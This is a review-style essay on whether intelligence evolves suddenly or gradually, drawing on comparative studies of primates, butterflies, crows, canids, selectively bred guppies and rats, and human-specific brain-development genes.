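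The final sample had 62 species. Species with many reports of one kind of behaviour tended to have many reports of the others, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.74. Reader and colleagues calculated the weighted sum of the five measures that captured the most variation between species. It captured 65 per cent of the variation, compared with the roughly 20 per cent expected if the measures had been unrelated. The researchers treat each species' score on this sum as a measure of general intelligence.

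| Group | Average score (standard deviations from the mean of the species studied) |
|---|---|
| Apes, excluding humans | 1.55 |
| Old World monkeys | −0.02 |
| New World monkeys | −0.26 |
| Lemurs and other prosimians | −0.48 |

Only the apes differed significantly from the other groups. The scores correlated with brain size on three of four measures, and they accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in laboratory performance among the 18 primates with both kinds of data. Observers may describe an ape's behaviour more generously than a lemur's. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the correlations persisted when the researchers removed the great apes, but it could still have inflated the apes' lead.

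When Reader and colleagues placed the scores on the primate family tree, the simplest history was that high intelligence evolved four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and the apes. This counts against the idea that high intelligence in primates required one exceptionally rare breakthrough. It doesn't establish that any of the four increases was sudden, because each happened somewhere on a branch millions of years long, and the scores reflect how often a species does something, not how difficult it is.

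A general factor across species describes how species differ, whereas *g* in humans describes how individuals differ, and either can exist without the other. *A Modular Mind?* reports that *g* explains about 40 per cent of the variation in humans and 23 to 44 per cent in mice. In that paper, Amici and colleagues (2012) reanalysed individual results from seven primate species and found that the species differed in overall performance but also had strengths in different areas, so a jump could have occurred in one ability alone.

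Lemurs are a useful check because their lineage separated from that of monkeys and apes about 60 million years ago and kept many ancestral traits. In *The lemur baseline*, Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave three lemur species the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of ten physical and six social tasks. Lemurs did worse overall than chimpanzees, orangutans, baboons and long-tailed macaques on the physical tasks but about as well on the social ones. The three lemur species did not differ significantly from one another, although a ruffed lemur's brain is 20 times as large as a mouse lemur's (a chimpanzee's is 230 times as large).

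Fichtel and colleagues take this as evidence of more continuity among primates than researchers used to assume. But part of the similarity comes from tasks that almost no animals could do. All three lemur species did better than chance on some tasks that involved reading a human's intentions or using pointing and similar cues to pick the right cup, though none followed a human's gaze more often than they looked up anyway. The comparison also left out two tasks because the lemurs failed them almost completely. No lemur learned the demonstrated solution to a problem, and only one used a tool. Because these failures are differences between the species, leaving them out makes the species look more alike.

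Small samples are a persistent weakness of this research. The baboon results above come from five animals. ManyPrimates, a collaboration between many laboratories and zoos, tries to solve this by running the same test at all its sites. *The Evolution of Primate Short-Term Memory* (2022) tested 421 primates from 41 species. An experimenter hid food under a cup, and the animal had to remember the right cup after a delay. Apes did best, followed by Old World monkeys, then New World monkeys and lemurs. Close relatives had similar scores, as one would expect if memory had mostly changed gradually, although a sudden jump in a distant ancestor would also leave all of its descendants with similar scores.

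### Self-control in 36 species

The best-known comparison that goes beyond primates is *The evolution of self-control*, by MacLean and colleagues (2014). They tested 567 animals from 36 species on two simple tasks. In the A-not-B task, an animal repeatedly finds food in the same place. The experimenter then moves the food elsewhere in full view of the animal, which has to resist searching in the old place. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to reach into the open end of an opaque cylinder for food. The experimenter then replaces the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal has to keep using the open end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall.

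Absolute brain volume predicted success better than anything else the researchers examined. Social group size was a poor predictor, as it was in Reader and colleagues' study. But the sample included few birds, and Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) found that ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws performed similarly to great apes in motor self-regulation, even though the birds' brains are a small fraction of the size. Crows' densely packed neurons may help to explain this. Whatever the explanation, the result shows that absolute brain size is a poor guide when comparing birds with mammals.

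The tasks may also measure less than the word "self-control" suggests. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back an unhelpful movement, which is all the cylinder task requires, from giving up a small reward now for a bigger one later. Parrots are among the best animals at waiting for a bigger reward, but the paper's full title asks whether they are poor at motor self-regulation or the cylinder task is a poor measure of it. *The comparative science of "self-control"* makes a similar objection to MacLean and colleagues' study and rejects the claim that the study gives insight into how self-control evolved.

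The 2025 paper *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalyses the A-not-B scores. Guessing among three cups would give a correct answer one time in three. The 14 species of monkeys and apes scored well above that, while prosimians, rodents and birds did not. The researchers infer that only monkeys and apes have this form of self-control. If so, it would have arisen on the same branch as one of the four major increases in the number of neurons for a given brain size.

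The evidence for such a sharp boundary is weak. The comparison includes six prosimian species, three bird species and one rodent species, and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate ability. The reanalysis also says MacLean and colleagues found no link between brain size and performance in other mammals, but that was true only of the A-not-B task. Brain size was linked to performance on the cylinder task and to the combined score. Beating chance is also a pass-or-fail criterion, which can make a gradual improvement look sudden.

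### Children and apes

None of these comparisons includes humans, and the gap between humans and other animals matters most. The central study of that gap is by Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who designed the Primate Cognition Test Battery and gave it to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and working out causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and judging what another individual sees or intends.

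On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. Chimpanzees were better than the children at using a stick to pull in something out of reach. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 per cent right and the two ape species between 33 and 36 per cent. The difference was greatest in social learning, where most of the children copied a demonstrated solution and hardly any of the apes did.

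Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have special skills for learning from other people, rather than simply more general intelligence than apes, and that these skills later allow them to acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge. If so, the original difference between individual humans and apes would be fairly narrow, however large its consequences in the history of stone tools and culture. This would also fit poorly with the idea that a leap in general intelligence set our species apart.

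The social result has drawn the most criticism. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) pointed out that a human ran the tests for every species, so the children watched a member of their own species, often with a parent beside them, while the apes watched a member of another. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins later argued in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* that such comparisons routinely confuse the effects of species with those of upbringing, since the children grow up in homes full of people who point, name things and play games, and the apes do not. These differences in testing and upbringing probably explain some of the gap. The objections apply much less to the physical tasks, where the chimpanzees did as well as the children even though a human ran those tests too.

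The physical result has a different weakness, in that the tests may not be sensitive enough to reveal a real difference between a chimpanzee and a child. Fichtel and colleagues report that when Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to long-tailed macaques and baboons, both did about as well as the great apes. Chimpanzees outperformed the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use, although a chimpanzee's brain is nearly six times as large.

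Age matters even more, because the children were toddlers while many of the apes were adolescents or adults. At two and a half, a child has years of rapid mental development ahead, so equal scores at that age don't imply equal ability later. Human adults would presumably get nearly every item right, so the tests couldn't measure how far ahead of the apes they were.

Language shows a similar pattern. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993) gave several hundred unusual spoken requests, such as putting one object into another, to a bonobo called Kanzi and a two-year-old girl. Each carried out roughly 70 per cent of them correctly, with Kanzi slightly ahead. The girl went on to speak in full sentences, which no ape has done. A comparison at that point alone would have made the most important difference between the two species look negligible.

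### Memory and practice

Chimpanzees seem to beat adult humans at one memory task. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) taught chimpanzees to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a touchscreen. In the hardest version, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them, and the animal had to touch the squares in order from memory. Ayumu, a young male, succeeded on about 80 per cent of trials, compared with about 40 per cent for university students.

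But Ayumu had years of practice with numerals that the students lacked. After extended practice, human volunteers in Silberberg and Kearns (2009) matched his accuracy. Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two people, who then outperformed him. Ayumu was also the best performer among a handful of animals, and an exceptional individual is a poor basis for comparing species. So the experiment is not good evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than humans. It is still notable that a chimpanzee can match a trained human at this kind of task.

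Practice matters just as much in comparisons that favour humans. A schooled adult has spent ten years or more sitting still, following instructions and solving puzzles on paper. A captive ape has usually had no such training, and may have grown up with less to explore than a wild one. When the adult outperforms the ape on an abstract problem, part of the difference comes from training. School also taught the adult to use other people's inventions, such as numerals, written words and maps, which make a single mind more capable.

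Comparing apes with adults who had grown up without language or teaching would measure the gap in untaught individual ability directly, but nobody could ethically run that experiment. Researchers can therefore say only that the gap lies somewhere between the rough equality of toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks and the enormous difference between schooled adults and any ape, and neither end of that range is a plausible estimate. Intensive training narrows the gap somewhat, as Kanzi's comprehension suggests, but decades of it have not brought any ape close to an ordinary ten-year-old. Humans therefore very likely have a large advantage in the capacity to learn, even if culture supplies most of what they learn.

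It is hard to say how large the gap is, because test scores have no natural unit and researchers could widen or narrow the gap by choosing harder or easier items. They also have no scores from earlier hominins, so they cannot compare the gain with an earlier rate of progress.

### Estimating an ancestor's ability

Researchers can try to estimate what an ancestor would have scored. They usually treat test scores like brain sizes and assume that the scores changed by a random walk along the family tree. The best estimate for any ancestor is then a weighted average of living species' scores, with more weight given to species separated from it by less time.

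Suppose humans score 100 on some test and chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all score 20. With data from only humans and chimpanzees, the method would put their last common ancestor halfway between them, at 60. Adding the other two apes lowers the estimate only to about 48, if the chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan lineages split from ours 7, 9 and 14 million years ago.

The real ancestor may well have scored 20, as all three of its ape relatives do today. In that case, our lineage gained 80 points and the chimpanzee's gained none. The method would put our gain at only 52, about a third too low, and the missing 28 points would appear as a decline in chimpanzees that never happened. As with brain size, the method also uses only the scores at the two ends of the branch, so it would spread a 50,000-year increase over seven million years.

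A more flexible model, like the one Venditti and colleagues used for brains, can let the human branch evolve faster than the others. That would bring the estimate closer to 20 and restore much of the missing increase. But we still wouldn't know when the increase happened, because fossils can be used to estimate brain size but not test performance.

Reader and colleagues used a different method, which looks for the history with the fewest changes. It has the opposite fault, because once researchers class each lineage as having either high or low intelligence, even the slowest improvement appears as a single switch. The method also treats gains and losses as equally likely. But brains use a lot of energy, so a lineage that no longer benefits from a large one might lose ability more easily than it gained it. High intelligence could then have evolved once, in the common ancestor of apes and Old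 World monkeys, and disappeared several times, though that history requires more changes than the four separate gains that Reader and colleagues prefer.

Living species are more informative about the minimum an ancestor could do. All great apes can work out where an experimenter has left food behind a screen, so their last common ancestor probably could too, unless each lineage acquired the ability separately. When only humans have an ability, living species can show that it arose after our lineage split from the chimpanzee's, but not whether it arose early, late or gradually.

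## Close relatives and breeding experiments

Every ancestor in the comparisons so far is a reconstruction. Researchers can get closer to the actual ancestor by comparing species that separated recently, because these have had less time to change and one of them is more likely to still resemble their last common ancestor. Breeding experiments get closer still, because the experimenters know exactly which animals the ancestors were and how many generations have passed.

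### Butterflies with enlarged learning centres

*Heliconius* is a genus of about 50 butterfly species from tropical America. The adults eat pollen, which no other butterflies do. Pollen supplies amino acids that help them live and reproduce for much longer than their relatives. They collect it from scattered plants along a regular route, called a trapline, which they have to remember.

Insects learn and remember largely with a pair of brain structures called mushroom bodies. Couto, Young and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres*, measured them in 318 wild butterflies from 41 species of *Heliconius* and related genera. Compared with the rest of the central brain, the mushroom bodies are about four times as large in *Heliconius* as in most of its relatives. Kenyon cells, the neurons that make up the mushroom bodies, number from about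 11,000 on each side of the brain in one relative to about 80,000 in one *Heliconius* species.

The extra neurons seem to form more of the same kind of circuit. Synapses are about as dense in *Heliconius* as in its relatives, and the main parts of the mushroom body have kept their proportions. The biggest change is in what the neurons process. The area that receives visual information is about twice as large as one would expect from the size of the area that receives smells. Other parts of the brain changed little. *Conservation of sensory pathways implies a localised change* reports that *Heliconius* detects and processes visual cues much as its relatives do, and *Distinct evolutionary trajectories of two integration centres* found no matching growth in the central complex, which insects use to navigate.

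Several teams have compared what the butterflies can learn. The teams offered them coloured or scented artificial flowers, some containing sugar and others bitter quinine. Later, they recorded which flowers each butterfly tried when all were empty. The table summarises the results.

| Task | Species compared | Did *Heliconius* do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a colour for 8 days | three *Heliconius*, three relatives | yes |
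| Remembering a colour for 13 days | two *Heliconius*, two relatives | yes |
| Learning that two colours together mean food but neither does alone | mainly one *Heliconius*, one relative | yes, though both learned it |
| Learning which pairs of colours mean food | one *Heliconius*, one relative | yes, the relative failed |
| Switching when the good and bad colours swap | three *Heliconius*, three relatives | no |
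| Learning shapes | six species in all | not overall |
| Remembering a smell for 8 days | two *Heliconius*, two relatives | no |

The hardest task used pairs of colours. For example, red with blue and purple with yellow might mean food, while red with yellow and purple with blue meant quinine. Every colour appeared in one food pair and one quinine pair, so a butterfly that learned only single colours would do no better than chance.

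The colour-memory results come from *Enhanced long-term memory and increased mushroom body plasticity in Heliconius butterflies* (Young, Alcalde Anton and colleagues, 2024). All six species learned the colour, but the relatives forgot it faster than *Heliconius* did. One relative, *Dryadula*, has mushroom bodies about twice the usual relative size, yet it remembered no better than the others. It also lacks the marked expansion of the visual area found in *Heliconius*, so memory for colours may depend more on what the additional neurons do than on how many there are.

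The same group expected *Heliconius* to do better at switching between colours, a common test of flexibility, but it didn't. Young, Melo-Flórez and colleagues (2024), in *Reversal learning of visual cues in Heliconiini butterflies*, conclude that a larger learning centre need not improve general ability. In tests with shapes, *Patterns of host plant use do not explain mushroom body expansion* found differences between species but no overall advantage for *Heliconius*.

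The smell experiment also helps to rule out motivation and experience as explanations. In *Modality-specific long-term memory enhancement in Heliconius butterflies*, Hodge, Alcalde Anton and colleagues (2025) raised all four species in similar cages and trained them in the same way. The relatives still remembered a smell after eight days, so their poor memory for colours can't be due to a general inability to remember for that long. When butterflies were trained on combinations of colour and smell and the two cues were then put in conflict, the species did not differ significantly in which cue they followed. Better visual memory in *Heliconius* therefore looks like a specialised skill that suits an animal with a long foraging route to remember. The two tasks with combined colours might point to something broader, but their evidence comes from very few species.

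A large increase in neurons might also bring only a modest increase in capacity. Couto and colleagues cite a model in which the mushroom body's capacity to store visual patterns grows with the logarithm of the number of Kenyon cells. An eightfold increase, from 10,000 cells to 80,000, would then add only three times as much capacity as a doubling. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability rises exponentially with the number of neurons, which would give a far bigger gain, but the two ideas concern different brains and abilities.

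The mushroom bodies enlarged about 12 to 18 million years ago, probably in more than one step. Couto and colleagues infer one increase in the common ancestor of *Heliconius* and its closest relative, *Eueides*, and a larger one on the branch leading to *Heliconius* alone. If the fourfold increase took six million years, the mushroom bodies doubled about every three million years. At four generations a year, that is 12 million generations per doubling, compared with about 68,000 for hominin brains at Gingerich's long-run rate. Without fossil brains, we can't rule out a much faster change, but even this unusually clear enlargement could have happened without a sudden leap.

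### Tool-making crows

New Caledonian crows make tools from sticks and leaves to pull insects out of holes. In *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009), Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues gave seven captive birds tasks that required using up to three tools in sequence to get food, such as a short tool to reach a longer one. The birds showed abilities that nobody had reported in the species before, but the researchers caution that such behaviour need not involve planning or reasoning by analogy.

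If general intelligence had jumped in New Caledonian crows, they should beat other crows at tasks unrelated to tools. In *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?*, Teschke, Wascher and colleagues (2013) gave the same physical and general learning tasks to New Caledonian crows and to carrion crows, which don't normally use tools. They also tested two of Darwin's finches, the woodpecker finch, which uses tools, and the small tree finch, which doesn't. The New Caledonian crows did better than the carrion crows on the physical tasks but not on general learning. The woodpecker finch did no better than the small tree finch on either.

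*Tool use as adaptation* suggests that crows might have gained more than finches because they use tools in more varied and complex ways, but notes that the researchers advise caution. A bird that has handled sticks all its life has also had more practice with objects, which could help it on a physical test even if its species had no inborn advantage. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a review of this and other work, says it is uncertain whether New Caledonian crows have better abilities beyond their technical skill.

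Some of the apparent intelligence in New Caledonian crows' toolmaking also exists in other crows. In one experiment, New Caledonian crows learned that a machine gave food for either large or small pieces of card. When they later had only big sheets, six of the eight birds tore off pieces matching the size that had earned food, apparently from memory. *Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template* reports a similar ability in hooded crows, which are close relatives of carrion crows and do not habitually make tools. The common ancestor of New Caledonian and hooded crows may therefore have had this ability before any of its descendants began making elaborate tools.

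The Hawaiian crow is a useful second case because it is not a close relative of the New Caledonian crow and probably began using tools separately. Rutz and colleagues (2016) tested 104 captive Hawaiian crows, nearly all of those alive at the time, and 78 per cent used tools without any training. Young birds developed the skill without seeing an adult do it. Hand-reared New Caledonian crows also start probing with sticks by themselves. Tool use in these birds seems to depend partly on an inherited tendency to pick up and insert objects, which might evolve with little change in general problem-solving.

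An earlier study credited the New Caledonian crow's tool use to an extraordinarily large brain. *Brains, tools, innovation and biogeography in crows and ravens* points out that the study lacked a family tree of crows and so couldn't account for shared ancestry. Researchers have reported tool use in 10 of the 40 species in the genus, and new feeding techniques in 17. The New Caledonian crow is by far the most accomplished toolmaker, but the evidence for a jump in its general intelligence is weak.

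### Dogs and wolves

Dogs separated from wolves at least 15,000 years ago, probably fewer than 20,000 generations ago. The wolf population that gave rise to dogs seems to have died out, so living wolves are cousins of dogs rather than their ancestors. But they are a much better stand-in for that ancestor than chimpanzees are for ours.

Dogs do worse than wolves on several tests. *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves* compared how 12 captive wolves, 14 dogs living in packs under the same conditions, and 12 pet dogs used various cues to choose between objects. Wolves were better at using causal cues, which reveal where food is through its physical effects. All three groups did about equally well with communicative and behavioural cues. The pack dogs and pet dogs did equally well on causal cues despite their different lives, so upbringing is unlikely to explain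 the wolves' advantage there.

Researchers have also found that wolves are better than dogs at judging quantities and, according to *Wolves Are Better Imitators of Conspecifics than Dogs*, at copying members of their own species. One possible reason, which *Difference in quantity discrimination in dogs and wolves* discusses, is that natural selection on dogs' individual problem-solving has weakened because many dogs don't need to hunt, defend a territory or search for a mate. Dogs also have smaller brains than wolves for their body size, as one would expect if brains use a lot of energy and dogs no longer need such large ones.

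Differences in motivation are harder to rule out. *Motivational Factors Underlying Problem Solving* notes that in many species, animals that keep exploring a problem are more likely to solve it, and that in several bird species, the individuals least afraid of new objects are also the quickest to solve new foraging tasks. A dog that gives up early or waits for human help would get a low score even if it understood the problem as well as a wolf. The differences found so far are consistent with a loss of some abilities, a change in temperament, or both. None suggests a large gain or loss in general intelligence.

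### Guppies bred for larger brains

Guppies are small freshwater fish that breed quickly. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defend an experiment in which they had bred guppies for large or small brains and then tested the results. *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search* explains the breeding method. The researchers started with three separate populations of 75 pairs each. They let each pair produce at least two broods before killing the parents to weigh their brains, then compared the weights with those expected for fish of that length. The offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their length became the parents of a large-brained line, and the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest became the parents of a small-brained line. The researchers repeated this in each generation and never mated full siblings.

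After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* takes the speed of the response as a sign that the necessary genetic variation already existed in the population. The difference reached 13.6 per cent in the fourth generation, according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*. Estimates for the fifth generation range from about 12.5 to 15.4 per cent. The higher estimate comes from *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, which also reports an 11.9 per cent difference in the number of neurons, so the larger brains had more neurons and not just more of other tissue.

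Large-brained females were better than small-brained females at learning to tell apart different numbers of symbols to get food. The biologists Healy and Rowe questioned whether this showed that larger brains improve learning. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that it did, and later experiments partly support them. Large-brained males were better at learning a route through a maze to a female. Selection for brain size also had little effect on eyesight, so differences in vision are unlikely to explain the females' result on a visual test.

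Personality is a more serious alternative explanation. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues, 2014) reports that large-brained guppies explored more in a new environment and released less of a stress hormone when confined. A calm, exploratory fish is likely to do better in an unfamiliar tank whatever its ability to learn, so fair tests are difficult to design even for two lines of the same species.

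Researchers taught 96 female guppies from the seventh generation which of two options gave food, then repeatedly switched which one did. Some animals eventually grasp the pattern in this kind of task and switch after a single mistake. Large-brained guppies learned and remembered better than small-brained ones, but they were no more likely to adopt an efficient strategy like this. The researchers think the difference in brain size was too small to produce one. The result fits a gradual improvement in learning, though it doesn't rule out that a much larger increase in brain size would produce a new strategy.

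### Maze-bright and maze-dull rats

Robert Tryon, a psychologist at the University of California, bred rats for maze performance rather than brain size. Starting in 1927, he ran each rat 19 times through a maze with 17 blind alleys and counted how often it entered one (Tryon, quoted in Hall 1951). He then mated the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, and those that made the most with each other. *Tryon's Rat Experiment* reports that after seven generations the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" strains barely overlapped. Machinery recorded the errors, so the experimenters' expectations could not easily have distorted the scores.

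The maze measured real and lasting differences among rats. *Individual Differences* (Tryon, 1942) reports that rats' scores on one half of the trials predicted their scores on the other half almost perfectly. Rats tested again six to eight months later, more than a third of a rat's lifespan, kept much the same ranking. But Tryon warned against treating the score as a measure of a general capacity to learn, or even of a capacity to learn every kind of maze.

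His warning proved right. Searle (1949) gave both strains a wide range of tests and found that the bright rats were not generally superior. They were more motivated than the dull rats by food, the reward in Tryon's maze, and less motivated to escape from water. Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, tested 100 descendants of the two strains. The dull rats were consistently better at telling visual signals apart and at relearning the task when the right and wrong signals were swapped. Markowitz and Becker concluded that the labels "bright" and "dull" were wrong for these strains.

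Upbringing also affects how well rats learn mazes. Cooper and Zubek (1958) raised rats from another pair of bright and dull strains in different surroundings. In ordinary laboratory cages, the dull rats made about 40 per cent more errors than the bright ones. The difference nearly vanished when both strains grew up with toys and other objects to explore, and disappeared when both grew up in bare cages. Wahlsten (1972), in *Genetic Experiments with Animal Learning*, reviewed many such breeding experiments and judged that both general and task-specific learning abilities matter. A breeder who selects on one test is likely to get animals that are good at that test, although the evidence does not exclude selection for general ability.

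### How fast selection works and what holds it back

The guppies show how quickly strong selection can change brain size. If the large-brained and small-brained lines moved equally far from the starting point, the higher fifth-generation figure means that the large-brained lines gained about 7 per cent in five generations, or 1.4 per cent per generation. That is more than a thousand times the average hominin rate per generation, and close to the 1.5 per cent implied by Gingerich's one-generation limit of 0.15 standard deviations. At this rate, brain size would double in about 50 generations. For apes with 25-year generations, that is about 1,250 years, which is too short for any fossil record to distinguish from an instantaneous change.

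The rate probably would not last. The difference between the guppy lines grew by 9 percentage points in the first two generations but by fewer than 5 in the next two. The breeders were drawing on existing genetic variation, and once most of that is used up, further growth depends on new mutations. The conditions were also artificial. The researchers bred from only one pair in five, chosen only for brain size, fed the fish regularly, and kept them away from predators. A wild population would rarely experience selection that strong on a single trait for dozens of generations.

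The large-brained guppies also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. This supports the idea that a larger brain has to take some of its energy from other organs. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity* tested whether the fish made up for their smaller guts by eating more readily or digesting better. They did neither, and large-brained females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks.

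If an increase in intelligence reduces the number of offspring an animal has, it must bring a large benefit for natural selection to favour it. Suppose that a larger brain reduced the number of offspring by 10 per cent. To make up for this, the offspring would have to be about 11 per cent more likely to survive and breed (1 / 0.9), or the parent would have to live long enough to have more of them. The benefit also depends on circumstances. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that a larger brain helped female guppies survive among predators but made no difference to males.

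Such drawbacks may explain why most lineages don't keep evolving larger brains, even though the guppies suggest that they often have the variation to do so. They also suggest that a burst of growth is most likely when something such as a new food changes the balance between benefits and drawbacks. *Heliconius* fits this pattern, because its mushroom bodies grew fastest on the branch where pollen feeding began, although the timing alone can't show which change came first. The drawbacks may sometimes be small enough for an enlarged structure to persist after its original use ends. *Heliconius aoede* has probably stopped eating pollen, yet its mushroom bodies are no smaller than those of the rest of the genus.

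## Genes and the single-mutation hypothesis

The guppy breeders enlarged brains by choosing among genetic variants that the fish already had. A new mutation could in principle act more abruptly, making the first individual to carry it much more intelligent than both parents. Most of the evidence on this comes from humans, because geneticists can compare our DNA with the complete genomes of other apes and with DNA from Neanderthal bones.

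### How changes in DNA affect brains

A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a particular protein. When cells copy their DNA, they sometimes copy a gene twice, which is called gene duplication. The original can then keep working as before while the spare copy changes. Spare copies are often incomplete, and an incomplete copy can produce a shortened protein that interferes with the full-length one.

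A regulatory change alters when or where cells make a protein, or how much of it they make, without changing the protein itself. Many regulatory changes affect enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of particular genes.

Either kind of mutation could have a large effect on the brain, because the cells that produce neurons, called progenitors, multiply before they do so. Ten doublings turn 1,000 progenitors into about a million, and an eleventh makes two million, so a mutation that added one round of division could double the number of neurons. *Functional synergy of a human-specific and an ape-specific metabolic regulator* (2024) explains that most neurons in the neocortex come from basal progenitors. In mice, about 90 per cent of these are a type that divides little, whereas in primates about half are basal radial glia, which divide much more.

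Many traits that vary by degree, such as height, are polygenic, meaning they depend on many genes with small effects. Such traits can change greatly without any large mutation, so a large total change is not evidence of one. Suppose brain size depended on 1,000 places in the genome, and at each place half of all copies were a variant that slightly enlarged the brain. Everyone has two copies of each place, so people would have an average of 1,000 enlarging variants out of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. Gingerich put the growth of hominin brains over 3.19 million years at 13.3 standard deviations, which in this example is about 300 more enlarging variants per person. Selection could achieve that by raising their share from 50 to 65 per cent, without a single new mutation. The genetic numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the effects of upbringing and health.

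### Genes found only in humans

The best-studied candidate for a mutation with a large effect is in the gene ARHGAP11B. According to *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* (2020), the gene arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. A later mutation gave its protein an ending that no other species has. *The Gliocentric Brain* (2018) attributes the gene's ability to multiply progenitor cells to that mutation, which replaced a single C in the DNA with a G.

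In embryonic mice, ARHGAP11B increases the number of basal progenitors and can produce folds in the normally smooth cortex. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) reports that ferrets with the gene had many more basal radial glia and produced neurons for longer. Heide and colleagues (2020) reported a larger and more folded neocortex in marmoset fetuses with the gene.

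The most direct comparison with apes uses organoids, small clusters of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. In *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* (2022), adding ARHGAP11B to chimpanzee organoids doubled their basal progenitors, and blocking its protein in human organoids reduced theirs to the chimpanzee level.

These results are good evidence that ARHGAP11B helped enlarge the human neocortex, but most of them concern cells and tissue rather than behaviour. One exception is Xing and colleagues (2021), who bred mice with the gene and found that they had a larger neocortex and more flexible memory. However, an improvement on one kind of test is not evidence of a sudden jump in intelligence.

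NOTCH2NL is a small family of genes that arose from partial copies of NOTCH2, a gene that helps cells communicate. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (2026) reports that several primates have similar DNA, but only humans seem to make the protein. The protein keeps progenitors multiplying for longer before they turn into neurons. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* (2021) reports that in mouse embryos one copy, NOTCH2NLA, increased the number of dividing basal progenitors. Another, NOTCH2NLB, had no effect on basal progenitors but helped maintain the progenitors closer to the centre of the brain. When researchers removed NOTCH2NL genes from human tissue, cells turned into neurons too early and fewer neurons formed overall.

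Some people are born with extra or missing NOTCH2NL genes, which provides a natural experiment on the effects of a single mutation. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* (2022) links missing genes to unusually small heads and extra genes to unusually large ones. But the people with large heads are not exceptionally intelligent as a group, and *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* (2020) associates such changes in gene number with neurological disorders. The mutations also affect neighbouring genes, so NOTCH2NL may not cause all of the effects. The 2020 paper also reports that after the NOTCH2NL genes appeared, they evolved to make less protein. A sudden increase in neuron production may therefore have needed later adjustments before it was fully useful.

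SRGAP2 affects how neurons connect more than how many there are. Dennis and colleagues (2012) estimated that duplications produced three partial copies of the gene, about 3.4, 2.4 and 1 million years ago. Charrier and colleagues (2012) put the second copy, SRGAP2C, into the developing neurons of mice. Its protein blocked the original gene's protein, so the neurons' spines, the tiny bumps where they receive signals, matured more slowly and became more numerous. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* includes SRGAP2C among the human-specific genes associated with the evolution of the frontal cortex.

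### TKTL1 and people with the older version

All of these duplications happened before modern humans and Neanderthals separated about 600,000 years ago. The gene TKTL1 changed more recently, and the modern human version of its protein differs from the Neanderthal version by a single amino acid. Pinson and colleagues (2022) found that the modern version produced more basal radial glia in mouse and ferret embryos, and that human organoids with the older version had fewer of them. They suggested that the change increased the number of neurons in the frontal lobe. The change cannot explain the growth of hominin brains in general, because Neanderthal brains were as large as ours without it.

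Critics soon pointed out that some living people have the older version. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues found 62 such people among about 450,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database (*Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, 2025). Most were women who also had a modern copy. Sixteen were men who had only the older version, because the gene is on the X chromosome and men have just one. One woman had two older copies.

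In brain scans of five unrelated carriers, the surface area and thickness of the frontal lobes mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar people without the variant. Four of nine men with only the older version had degrees, a slightly lower share than among similar men.

Five scans are too few to rule out a modest effect, and they don't measure the number of neurons. Biobank volunteers also tend to be healthier and better educated than average, so the sample may be missing people with serious difficulties. But if this mutation had made modern humans much more intelligent than their parents, people without it should differ noticeably from everyone else, and they apparently don't.

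Molz and colleagues extended the search to 37 other protein changes that researchers had thought all living people shared, and found people with the older version at 17 of them. For one gene, SSH2, they compared 19 carriers of the older version with similar people and saw no clear difference in health, body size or education. According to *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development* (2020), fewer than a hundred proteins have changes that became universal in modern humans after the split from Neanderthals. A protein change that made our species suddenly more intelligent would have to be on that list, and a change comes off the list when researchers find ordinary people who have the older version.

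The table compares the dates of the main candidates. The date for NOTCH2NL is the usual estimate.

| Gene | Type of change | When | Main effect in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARHGAP11B | partial duplication, then a one-letter mutation | about 5 million years ago, then later | more basal progenitors |
| NOTCH2NL | partial duplications, later modified | 3 to 4 million years ago | progenitors multiply for longer |
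| SRGAP2C | partial duplication | about 2.4 million years ago | more connections, which mature slowly |
| TKTL1 | one-letter mutation | within the last 600,000 years | more basal radial glia |

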